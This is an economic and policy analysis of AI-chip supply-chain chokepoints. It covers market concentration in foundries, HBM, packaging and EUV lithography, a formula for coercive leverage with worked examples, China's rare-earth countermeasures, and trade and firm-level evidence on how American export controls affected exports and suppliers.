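TSMC had 75 percent of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market-research firm Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6 percent and SMIC 5 percent. TSMC's share was 65 percent in the spring of 2024, and AI chips have driven much of the rise. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 percent for the second quarter of 2026, close to Counterpoint's 73 percent.

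Foundry revenue covers chips of every kind, and at the most advanced nodes TSMC's share is about 90 percent. According to the OECD, TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that its technology went into 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators. Two other firms, Intel and Samsung, can manufacture at this level. Both had 2 nm devices on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But AI chip designers have mostly stayed with TSMC, and Samsung is still trying to raise the share of its 2 nm chips that work.

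The OECD's *The chip landscape* uses a database of wafer capacity to measure the same stage. It reports that, as of September 2025, five economies held 87 percent of the world's capacity and ten companies held about half. Capacity is far less concentrated than foundry revenue because the count includes factories for power chips, sensors and ordinary memory. For logic chips below 20 nm, Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million, with all wafers converted to eight-inch equivalents.

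China's capacity in older logic is much larger, at 4.23 million wafers a month, but China cannot use it to make AI chips. Of the 48 factories in the database that can make advanced logic, 96 percent make nothing else, and the OECD notes that a plant optimised for analog or power chips cannot produce logic or memory.

Only three companies make HBM in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. Two of the three are Korean, so a control on HBM depends on South Korea's cooperation or on American rules that apply to Korean factories.

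Ordinary chip packaging is widely available, and Varadarajan and colleagues put 30 percent of the capacity in mainland China and 28 percent in Taiwan. Advanced packaging for AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes CoWoS capacity as essentially under TSMC's control, although Samsung and Intel have been building up packaging of their own. TSMC expanded its capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later.

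Packaging and memory limited the number of AI chips made in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production. Phone and computer makers used most of the remaining logic, and a foundry can shift wafers from phones to AI chips if AI customers pay enough. There was no comparable capacity to divert for HBM or CoWoS. The December 2024 ban on HBM sales to China therefore covered one of the two inputs in shortest supply. Logic supply has since tightened, and TrendForce reported that TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026.

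American companies earned 47 percent of manufacturing equipment revenue in 2022, Japanese companies 26 percent and European companies 18 percent, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. The largest American suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the largest Japanese supplier is Tokyo Electron, and the largest European supplier is ASML. These shares don't show how the firms specialise, which matters because a factory can't make up for a missing type of machine by buying more of another.

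The table shows the B200's cost and the number of firms that can supply each part. Epoch AI does not price the last three rows separately in its estimate, because TSMC recovers the cost of its machines through wafer prices and Nvidia pays for design software out of its margin.

| Stage | Cost per B200 | Share of a $35,000 price | Firms able to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (Nvidia's margin) | $28,600 | 82% | Several, with Nvidia far ahead |
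| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 8% | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 3% | TSMC for nearly all AI chips; Samsung and Intel have some capacity |
| Dies and memory lost in packaging | $1,000 | 3% | – |
| Logic dies | $900 | 3% | Three: TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| Boards, power parts, assembly | $500 | 1% | Many |
| Design software | in the margin | small | Two dominant: Synopsys and Cadence |
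| EUV lithography machines | in the logic dies | well under 3% | One: ASML |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | in the machines | smaller still | One: Zeiss |

A supplier's share of the price is a poor guide to how hard that supplier would be to replace. Nvidia receives 82 percent of the price, but a buyer who lost access to Nvidia could turn to AMD or rent Google chips, with some loss in software and performance. A foundry that lost access to ASML would have no other source of EUV machines.

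### Why ASML has no rival in EUV

According to the OECD, a factory needs EUV machines to make chips at 5 nm and below. The B200's dies come from a TSMC process in that range. TSMC charges $900 for them, which is under 3 percent of the chip's price. The share that goes to ASML, which makes the EUV machines, is far smaller, because the $900 also pays for TSMC's other machines, staff, materials and profit.

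Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are hard to build partly because air and glass absorb EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML's EUV machines therefore work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. They produce the light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light that reaches it, so about 2 percent is left after eleven reflections. A slightly less reflective mirror slows the whole machine, and any unevenness in its surface blurs the pattern. The German optics company Carl Zeiss is the only maker of these mirrors for production machines.

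According to the OECD's competition paper, ASML secured its most important suppliers by buying the firm that made its light sources and taking a 24.9 percent stake in the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. A rival would have to develop its own light source and mirrors as well as its own machine, and make them work together reliably enough to run day and night in a factory. Japan's Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines but have not managed to bring an EUV system to market. The light-source company, Cymer, is in California, which is partly why American rules can apply to a Dutch machine.

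A newcomer also has little financial incentive to compete with ASML. Siegel's *Chokepoints, Tollbooths, and the Complexity of the Sovereign Semiconductor Industry* puts ASML's annual revenue at $37.7 billion, less than half of Nvidia's revenue for one quarter in early 2026. Only a handful of chipmakers buy EUV machines, and they have already tuned their processes to ASML's. An entrant would have to spend many years and a great deal of money before its first sale, with no assurance that those customers would switch.

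This reasoning explains why no company has challenged ASML, but it is a weaker reason to think no state could. A government that cannot buy the machine at any price doesn't need its own version to earn a profit or match ASML's speed, so commercial barriers matter less to it, though the technical barriers remain.

### Market shares, node labels and replaceability

Market shares in memory change quickly. SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 64 to 50 percent in a year, at the start of which Samsung's was 15 percent. Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with $8.7 billion of HBM sales against $7.6 billion, as reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Both figures are rough because Bernstein inferred them from Korean export statistics by region. The likely cause is a delay in customers' approval of SK Hynix's HBM4. The same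 three companies supplied nearly the whole market throughout. For anyone trying to cut off a buyer, the number of capable suppliers matters more than their ranking, and it changes over years rather than quarters. But new suppliers can emerge. In DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, the Chinese company CXMT's share of revenue rose from 4 to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026.

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of the suppliers' market shares and equals 1 for a monopoly. For HBM companies, the index fell from 0.48 to 0.39 over that year because Samsung caught up. When the same companies are grouped by country, it rose from 0.67 to 0.72 because Samsung also took market share from Micron. The company index is more useful to a buyer worried about prices, but the country index is more useful for export controls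 because a single government can order all its companies to stop selling.

In *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a trade study from the EconPol network, Hillrichs and Wölfl (2025) calculated this index for exporting countries using 72 customs codes, which cover 27 kinds of finished chip, 29 kinds of equipment and 16 kinds of material. Trade under these codes came to $1.2 trillion in 2022 and involved about 70 countries. China, Taiwan and Korea exported about half of the finished chips.

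Hillrichs and Wölfl warn that export shares tend to understate concentration in narrow products, because customs codes group AI processors with ordinary ones. Customs data also miss chips that a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese customer. Hillrichs and Wölfl left out design, the stage that earns most of the money from an AI chip, because no detailed data exist on trade in design services.

Capacity figures also fail to capture differences in quality. The OECD cautions that node size alone is not a meaningful measure, and that below about 14 nm the labels owe more to new transistor designs and marketing than to physical dimensions. Its "advanced logic" category runs from just under 20 nm down to the smallest node in production, so it groups a 14 nm line with a 3 nm line. The OECD also counts the maximum number of wafers a factory could process, regardless of how many of the chips on them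 work. Suppose two factories each process 10,000 wafers a month with 60 large dies on each wafer. If 60 percent of the dies work in one factory and 20 percent in the other, they produce 360,000 and 120,000 good dies, but the database lists the same capacity for both. China's capacity of 0.39 million wafers a month is therefore not enough information to work out how many AI chips it could make.

Concentration doesn't prove that buyers have no alternative. TSMC's 75 percent share reflects what customers chose when they were free to choose, and some of them would have gone to Samsung or Intel if TSMC had been closed to them. Market shares don't show how well those customers would have done there, which depends on yields, the cost of redesigning a chip for another factory's process, and whether the factory had spare capacity.

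A Chinese buyer is in a different position because the controls bind Samsung and Intel as well as TSMC. Three foundries under the same rules are little better for that buyer than one. Its most important alternative may be a Chinese foundry that is far inferior and has a very small share of the world market for advanced chips. To judge how much a cut-off would harm the buyer, a researcher needs to know how good that foundry is and how quickly it could grow.

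## How a small share of value can give large leverage

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. If it is 3 and one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to the others', buyers cut their purchases from that supplier by about 3 percent relative to the others. Economists can use this elasticity and two spending shares to estimate how much a country would lose if a supplier stopped selling to it.

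### A formula for the loss

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) derives such an estimate from a model of a "hegemon", a country that controls important inputs and threatens to withhold them from foreign firms that don't do what it asks. A firm complies as long as complying costs it less than losing the inputs. The hegemon's power over the firm is therefore the loss the firm would suffer without those inputs, after switching to its best remaining alternatives.

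Their full formula distinguishes finance from other industries, and domestic suppliers from foreign ones. Maggiori (2026), in *Geoeconomic Pressure*, a set of slides, gives a short version for a single input:

loss ∝ −W × ln(1 − w) / (s − 1)

W is the share of the target's spending that goes to the input, w is the share of spending on the input that the sender of the threat controls, and s is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. The minus sign makes the loss positive because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative.

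The full version reduces to the short one if the target spends a fixed share of its budget on each kind of input whatever the price, and if it can replace a foreign supplier with a domestic one as easily as with another foreign one. In their estimates, Clayton and colleagues drop the second assumption and set the elasticity between home and foreign goods at half the elasticity among foreign suppliers.

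The proportionality sign leaves out a constant, which Simonovska (2026) gives as β/(1 − β) in *Discussion of “Geoeconomic Pressure”*. β measures returns to scale. Clayton and colleagues set it at 0.8, which means that a firm using 1 percent more of every input produces about 0.8 percent more output. This makes the constant 4.

### A worked example

Suppose a country spends 2 percent of its input budget on a component and the sender controls 90 percent of the supply. The natural logarithm of the remaining share, 0.1, is −2.30. Multiplying its absolute value by 0.02 gives 0.046, and dividing that by s − 1 gives the loss. The loss is 2.3 percent if s is 3 and 23 percent if s is 1.2.

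The tenfold difference comes from how the model treats the remaining suppliers. Losing 90 percent of the supply raises the component's effective price, which is what the buyer would have to spend to get the same use out of what is left. The price rises by a factor of 10 to the power 1/(s − 1), which is about 3.2 for s = 3 and 100,000 for s = 1.2. No one would pay 100,000 times the price, but the figure gives a sense of how poor the remaining options are. The buyer's total costs rise by much less because the component makes up only 2 percent of the budget.

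| Share the sender controls | Loss at s = 6 | Loss at s = 3 | Loss at s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 23% |
| 99% | 1.8% | 4.6% | 46% |

These figures are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages when small, and they leave out the constant of 4. Including it turns the loss of 2.3 percent into a fall of about 9 percent in the profits of the firms that use the component. In the model, profits can be as little as a fifth of national income, in which case income would fall by about 1.8 percent. With the same profit share, the 23 percent loss becomes a fall of about 60 percent in profits and 12 percent in income.

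The loss rises steeply as the sender approaches full control. Raising control from 90 to 99 percent doubles the loss, while raising it from 50 to 59 percent increases it by less than a third. If control falls from 90 to 50 percent at s = 1.2, the loss drops from 23 to about 7 percent, so a target that finds other suppliers for part of its needs avoids most of the loss.

Allied unity matters more than adding up market shares would suggest. American firms earn 47 percent of the world's revenue from chipmaking equipment, Japanese firms 26 percent and European firms 18 percent. If Chinese purchases had the same split and all machines were alike, the United States, Japan and Europe together would have nearly four times the leverage of the United States alone. If Japan left the group, its leverage would fall by more than half, even though Japan supplies only a quarter of the machines. Clayton and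 colleagues make the same point about finance, where a small or medium-sized economy could withstand much of the pressure from an American-led coalition if a rival service had a 10 percent market share.

### Where the formula breaks down

As the elasticity s approaches 1, the loss grows without limit, and at exactly 1 the formula divides by zero. At an elasticity of 1, buyers need at least a little from every supplier, so losing a supplier with even 1 percent of the market would stop production. This is still true below 1, but s − 1 is then negative, so the formula wrongly shows a gain for the target. The loss is also infinite when the sender controls the entire supply. Clayton and colleagues therefore assume that s is above 1 and that the sender's share, w, is below 100 percent.

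The inputs that matter most for AI chips, such as EUV machines and HBM, are close to both limits. For these inputs, the formula shows that a cut-off would be very costly but doesn't give a usable estimate of the cost.

Leverage also depends on the stage of the value chain. A foundry may have no substitute for an EUV machine, but a company that trains AI models can replace one advanced chip with several weaker ones by using more electricity and engineering work. The elasticity of substitution is therefore higher for the company than for the foundry, and a large loss at one stage can have a smaller effect on the AI models.

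The model also assumes that the target is too small to affect world prices, and it calculates the loss for one firm while the others keep their access. China is a very large buyer, so if all its firms lost access at once, their orders would push up prices at the remaining suppliers, and the loss would be larger than the formula gives.

Clayton and colleagues describe their horizon as the medium run, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases but the country has not had time to build new industries. This horizon does not cover the first weeks of a ban, when firms may have no alternative, or a ban that has lasted four years.

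*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) models the first weeks after trade stops. It treats each of fifty industries in eighty economies as a producer that can't make up for a lack of one input with more of another. Prices stay fixed, and shortages spread by rationing. For each pair of countries, the model estimates how much each side would lose if they stopped trading, and the difference is the measure of power. The ranking of countries hardly changes across years or realistic parameter values, which suggests that uncertainty about substitution affects the estimated losses more than it affects which side has more power. But with only fifty industries, the model can't separate AI chips from other electronics.

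### Which terms the data supply

Input-output tables can supply W, at least for broad industries, but only part of w, because they show where firms created value and not which goods the sender's law covers. Counting by the seller's country would put w near zero for a chip that TSMC makes for a Taiwanese designer, but the foreign direct product rule makes it close to 100 percent.

Broad categories also hide dependence. Clayton and colleagues estimated American and Chinese power over other countries in 2019, treating all goods and non-financial services as one group. Of the countries they used as illustrations, China was the least exposed to the American-led coalition, because it makes so much of what it uses. It could still depend severely on a few chip inputs. They add that the same grouping may hide China's high share of rare earths and other minerals that the chip industry needs.

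Value-added tables don't include s, so Clayton and colleagues take their values from earlier research, using 6 for goods and 1.78 for finance. At s = 6, the example above gives a loss of only 0.9 percent. But 6 is an average for all goods and is probably far too high for advanced chips. Even product-level estimates usually come from responses to tariffs, which raise prices but don't cut off supply.

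*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extract reports of export controls from companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. It also calculates American leverage over China by industry, using trade data from 2018, before the main chip controls. According to Simonovska, firms in the industries with the highest leverage were about 2.8 times as likely to report export controls as those in the median industry. This suggests that Washington targets industries where the formula gives the largest loss, but it doesn't test whether Chinese buyers lost that much.

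The elasticity also rises with time, because buyers redesign products and new suppliers appear. In the same data, Chinese firms subject to export controls were about 25 percentage points more likely than other Chinese firms that discussed such controls to say they had raised research spending as a result. This is evidence of effort but not yet of substitution, because research can fail and companies may exaggerate it to please investors or officials.

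Economies of scale can speed up the process. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a domestic alternative becomes more productive as more firms use it. This is plausibly true of AI chips too, since developers who move from Nvidia's software to Huawei's find bugs in it and write tools for it. A hegemon that wants to keep its power then has a reason to sell cheaply and limit its threats, so that foreign alternatives stay small.

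This is probably the best theoretical argument for selling H200s to China. Its weakness is that in the simplest version of the model, the hegemon wants only payments or concessions and loses nothing when the target prospers. The chip controls are meant to deny China computing power, and every H200 sold gives it more. Whether sales help American leverage more than they help Chinese AI depends on how much the sales slow Huawei, which can't be determined from the model.

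### Other definitions of a chokepoint

Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that states can "weaponize" interdependence when they have legal authority over the hubs of a global network. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, describes the two effects they identified. A state can deny its adversaries access to the hub (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from whatever passes through it (the panopticon effect). The H200 licences combine the two, because they restrict access to the chips and require applicants to tell Washington who will use them remotely.

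The network account explains cases that a formula based on direct purchases misses, such as ASML, an example Clayton and colleagues use. ASML is Dutch, so classifying sales by the seller's country puts none of its sales to China under US control. But ASML depends on American suppliers, and Washington could threaten to apply the foreign direct product rule unless ASML stops selling to China. The network account has no equivalent of s, however, so it identifies who can make a threat but does not estimate how much the threat would cost the target.

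In *Chokepoints* (2025), Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, sets three conditions for a chokepoint. One country or a close group of allies must dominate the supply, buyers must lack a ready substitute, and a cut-off must hurt the target much more than those imposing it. The first two conditions correspond roughly to w and s. The formula leaves out the third because it counts only the target's loss. Losses on the imposing side matter for chips because firms that lose sales, such as Nvidia and ASML, lobby their governments, and an expensive control is harder to keep up for years.

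Both the formula and Fishman's conditions give market share a large role, which some researchers think is misleading. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a chokepoint's strength also depends on switching costs, inventories, and how long it takes to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. Suppose one country makes 90 percent of each of two chemicals, and W is the same for both. Buyers hold a year's stock of the first, and another producer could replace it within six months, so a ban would reduce their production only slightly. Buyers hold one month's stock of the second, and a new plant would take three years to build, so a ban would leave them short for nearly three years.

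In principle the elasticity s could capture these differences, but a single value can't describe a buyer who has no substitute for three years and several afterwards. For a control on AI, this timing may matter more than the size of the eventual loss. A two-year delay in making advanced chips could be important even if the industry catches up completely.

### China's leverage over materials

China has chokepoints of its own and has used them in response to American controls. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) counts rare earths among the inputs that give a country power because of physical constraints. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into strong magnets. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

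The formula is a poor measure of this leverage. If a country spent 0.01 percent of its input budget on rare earths and China controlled 90 percent of them, the formula would give a loss of only about 0.1 percent at s = 1.2. The loss would reach 2.3 percent only at s = 1.01. But an electric motor designed around a rare-earth magnet can't run without it, so the metals are complements to everything else in the motor. Their share of spending is therefore almost no guide to the damage from losing them.

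In August 2023, China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and military equipment. In December 2024, a day after the large American package of controls on HBM and equipment, it banned exports of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. The same notice largely banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States, and tightened reviews of graphite exports.

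In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October it announced controls on five more, and on processing technology, equipment, some battery materials and industrial diamonds. For the first time the rules also covered products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths. These rules resemble the foreign direct product rule and could have forced a manufacturer in a third country to ask Beijing for permission to export.

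The two governments agreed a truce before the October measures had been in force long enough to show their effect. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the measures for a year from November 2025 and separately suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States suspended the rule that would have extended its Entity List to affiliates. The April licences and the ban on sales to American military users stayed in place, so China could still slow deliveries of the most important magnet metals without breaking the truce.

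| Chinese measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first part | Dual-use goods for US military users | In force |
| December 2024, second part | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the US; stricter graphite reviews | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some foreign-made products | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

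The clearest evidence that materials can win concessions on chips comes from 2025, when Washington lifted its restriction on chip design software after China agreed to license magnet exports again. The evidence that magnets also influenced the H200 decision is weaker. Trump announced the sales in December 2025, about a month after the truce began, and *The Chip of the Iceberg* (EMC², 2026), an opinion newsletter, calls the approval a trade of AI chips for magnets. The timing is consistent with that, but also with other explanations, such as the 25 percent fee and the wish to keep Chinese customers on American technology.

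China's behaviour is also some evidence against a direct swap. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing was itself restricting imports. If it had given up valuable leverage to obtain H200s, it would probably have bought them more eagerly. It may instead have wanted the precedent, or a calmer relationship in which Washington was less likely to add controls.

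Both governments extended the truce as it neared its end. On 9 November 2026, a day before the October 2025 measures would have taken effect, China extended their suspension for two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The United States extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date, 10 January 2027. The two sides had held a video call on trade three days earlier (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026). Their extensions also covered tariffs, port fees and restrictions on specific companies. The matching dates suggest that each government keeps its suspended rules as a bargaining chip against the other's.

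The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect ten days later, but the truce held. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. In this case, China's leverage had not prevented Washington from tightening the chip controls. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes Beijing as waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule while keeping retaliation in reserve, partly because Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027.

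## What trade and company data show happened after the controls

The leverage formula estimates the loss that a cut-off could cause, while customs records and company accounts show what exporters and buyers actually did. Simply comparing the years before and after 2022 would mix the effect of the controls with the effects of a pandemic shortage, the slump that followed it and China's own factory-building programme. Economists therefore compare the goods or firms that the controls targeted with others that faced similar conditions but were left alone, and measure how differently the two groups changed. The reliability of this method, called difference-in-differences, depends on how well the comparison group is chosen.

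### Exports of chips and machines to China

The broadest estimate of this kind for trade comes from Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They collected monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The data cover 32 codes from the Harmonized System (HS), the international classification of traded goods, including 17 for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and related parts, and two for wafers and chemicals. They then marked which codes were affected by each of four American rules, from June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. They left out the Entity List because it restricts sales to named companies, not to the whole country.

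Suppose that after a rule, exports of a restricted product fall by 30 percent to China and by 10 percent to everyone else, a gap of 20 points. If unrestricted chip-industry goods also did 5 points worse in China than elsewhere, the estimated effect of the rule is only the remaining 15 points. Because the four rules reached different product codes at different times, a simple model would use codes that were already restricted as a benchmark for codes restricted later. To avoid this in their month-by-month estimates, Bonnet and colleagues used a "staggered" version, which compares a code only with codes that no rule had yet reached.

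| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China | Change in chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −22% |
| The six others together | +66% | No clear change |
| European Union | +139% | No clear change |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weak evidence) |
| South Korea, Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

American chip exports fell, as intended, but the estimate of how much is imprecise. The preferred figure of 21.6 percent is only just statistically significant at the 10 percent level, and a method that counts only continuing trade gives 36 percent. American chip exports to China had begun to fall in the second half of 2021, a year before the main controls. Bonnet and colleagues checked the other countries' exports month by month for trends that predated the controls and found none, but they do not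 report the same check for the United States.

The rise in equipment sales by other countries is much clearer. Annual sales rose by about $11.5 billion, from a base of roughly $17 billion. The increase was 28 percent after the October 2022 rule and 74 percent after the November 2023 rule. Chinese chipmakers bought more from Dutch, German and Japanese suppliers, while American suppliers sold about as much as before.

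Taiwan is the exception because its exports of both chips and equipment fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to the foreign direct product rule and to Taiwan's close ties with American chip companies, for which TSMC manufactures. Japan sold China more machines but probably fewer chips. A fall in chip sales would fit an earlier study by Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura (2024), which, according to Bonnet and colleagues, found that Japanese exports of high-end chips to China fell significantly after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. American rules therefore seem to have restricted Japanese chip sellers more than toolmakers, at least until Japan adopted its own equipment controls in 2023.

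The American rules may not have caused all of the equipment boom. China was subsidising new factories throughout the period, and subsidies that raised demand for the restricted machines would look the same in these data as a reaction to the controls. Bonnet and colleagues could not completely rule out this explanation. When they allowed Chinese demand to move separately for each broader, four-digit group of products, the estimated increase fell from 66 to about 37 percent. That is still large, but the drop suggests that a good part of the headline figure may be due to Chinese industrial policy.

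They also convert the results into export-tax equivalents, the tax that would have changed trade by the same amount. They divide the percentage change in exports by the trade elasticity, the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises 1 percent. At an elasticity of 5, a common value for manufactured goods, the 21.6 percent fall in American chip exports corresponds to a tax of 4.3 percent. At an elasticity of 3 the tax is 7.2 percent, and at 7 it is 3.1 percent. The rise in other countries' equipment exports corresponds to a subsidy of 13 percent. Simple division is accurate only for small changes, though, and a compound calculation with the same elasticity gives a subsidy closer to 10 percent.

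The tax of about 4 percent seems small for a policy that aims to deny China the best chips because it is an average over all the chips under a set of customs codes. No exporter faced a tax near 4 percent. A complete ban on a fifth of the trade, with no restriction on the rest, would give about the same figure.

### What the customs codes hide

Trade data reveal little about AI chips, mainly because the product codes are too broad. One six-digit code covers all "processors and controllers", from the microcontroller in a washing machine to an Nvidia H100. Another covers all memory, so HBM is counted with the memory in a cheap phone. A third chip code includes solar panels. Of the 13 chip codes, Bonnet and colleagues count 11 as restricted from October 2022, although the rule covered only a small class of advanced products within them. Most of the trade they treat as controlled was therefore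 legal, which biases their estimate of the controls' effect towards zero.

A second difficulty is that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and, before the testing condition of January 2026, did not need to pass through an American port on the way to China. The 22 percent fall in American chip exports therefore largely reflects other companies' products. The 26 percent fall from Taiwan is probably the better indicator for AI chips, though it includes other chips too. Many AI chips also cross borders inside servers, which customs officers record as computers, and none of the 32 codes covers computers.

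Equipment codes are hardly better. A single code covers most of the machines that make integrated circuits, so the data do not distinguish DUV lithography machines that the Dutch government would still license from those it would not. Other codes on the list cover vacuum pumps, fans and filters with many uses outside chip factories. The data also record where a machine was shipped from, not who owns the company that made it. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, builds machines in Singapore, so some of Singapore's 94 percent increase may come from American firms.

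These limits also weaken the test for re-routing. If exporters were sending restricted goods to China through a neighbouring country, exports to that neighbour should rise after each rule. Bonnet and colleagues repeated the comparison with the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in place of China. American exports of chips and equipment to ASEAN did not change significantly. Equipment exports from the other economies rose by 21 to 36 percent, depending on whether the sample included China. Some of those machines may have been sent on to Chinese factories, or Southeast Asian countries may have been building chip factories themselves.

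Bonnet and colleagues tested only American exports to ASEAN countries and did not examine what those countries then sent to China. Their test also leaves out servers, the form in which a smuggler would most likely move AI chips. The lack of a rise in American exports is therefore weak evidence that no diversion took place. Researchers looking for smuggling usually compare one country's export records with its trading partner's import records.

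### Buying ahead of a deadline

China's total imports of chipmaking equipment nearly doubled in December 2023 from a year earlier, then eased during 2024. Bonnet and colleagues think the increase came partly from Chinese firms buying machines before the Netherlands and Japan cut off supply. Such purchases can make a control look useless just before it takes effect.

A Chinese factory might plan to buy ten machines a year for three years. If its managers come to expect during the first year that a ban will start in the second, they might buy 25 machines at once and none after the ban takes effect. First-year purchases would then be 150 percent higher than planned, while the three-year total would be 25 machines instead of 30, a fall of 17 percent. Both figures are correct, but a researcher needs all three years of data to measure the ban's effect.

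Chip exports to China from the six economies other than the United States did not clearly change on average over the whole period, but that average combines an early rise with a later fall. Exports were about 15 percent above the expected level in the month a rule took effect and the month after, then fell to 23 percent below it by the eighth month and 36 percent below by the tenth. Buyers seem to have rushed orders through and then bought less, either because they already had stock or because the rules had begun to restrict sales.

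Equipment exports followed the opposite pattern, changing little at first and then rising strongly after about eight months. Bonnet and colleagues interpret the sustained rise as a sign that Chinese firms had made a lasting switch to new suppliers. They may be right, but their estimates follow each rule for only ten months, and their data end in August 2024, too early to show whether a slump followed.

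Stockpiled machines are also more useful to the buyer than stockpiled chips. A year's supply of components runs out after a year, whereas an etching machine works for many years if the factory can get spare parts and servicing. Early buying makes an equipment control look less effective in the trade figures than it was, but part of the failure is real. The delay between Washington's rule and those of its allies gave China time to gain production capacity that a prompt, coordinated control would have denied it. The most useful lesson in the trade data is probably about timing, more than about whether equipment controls can work.

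### What the controls cost American suppliers

The controls also reduced American exporters' sales. The share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper that uses export records with the government's control classifications.

The most detailed evidence on the companies concerned comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. They matched the dates on which BIS put Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two related lists with a commercial database of which firms supply which others, to identify American companies with a listed customer. They compared these companies with others of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to any listed customer.

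In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and multiplying that by the 156 suppliers gives the study's headline figure of $130 billion. Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison firms. Operating profit fell by an amount equal to a quarter of its average. Banks charged the suppliers higher interest and lent for shorter periods. The suppliers' capital investment did not fall significantly.

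Affected suppliers also lost business with Chinese customers that were not listed. They ended relationships with these customers 50 to 75 percent more often than comparison firms did, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared these customers would be listed next or would resell to listed firms, for which the supplier could be liable. The suppliers did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

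The study has several limits as evidence about AI chips. Its share-price events run from 2010 to 2022 and cover many industries, so it mostly describes restrictions on named companies from before the country-wide rules. The supply-chain database relies on public sources such as filings and press releases, so a company that stops mentioning an awkward customer may appear to have stopped selling to it. For the revenue and employment estimates, Crosignani and colleagues dropped 17 of the 156 suppliers because the first listing of their customer was not the one that hurt their share price most. This could raise the estimated losses, although they say including those suppliers gives similar but noisier results.

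Another, more basic reason the result may not carry over to Nvidia is that AI chips usually had other buyers. Losing a customer hurts a supplier if it is left with unsold products. Crosignani and colleagues found no replacement buyers for the suppliers in their sample. But TSMC's advanced production lines were fully booked by mid-2026, so a wafer that was not made into a chip for China could be made into one for an American data centre.

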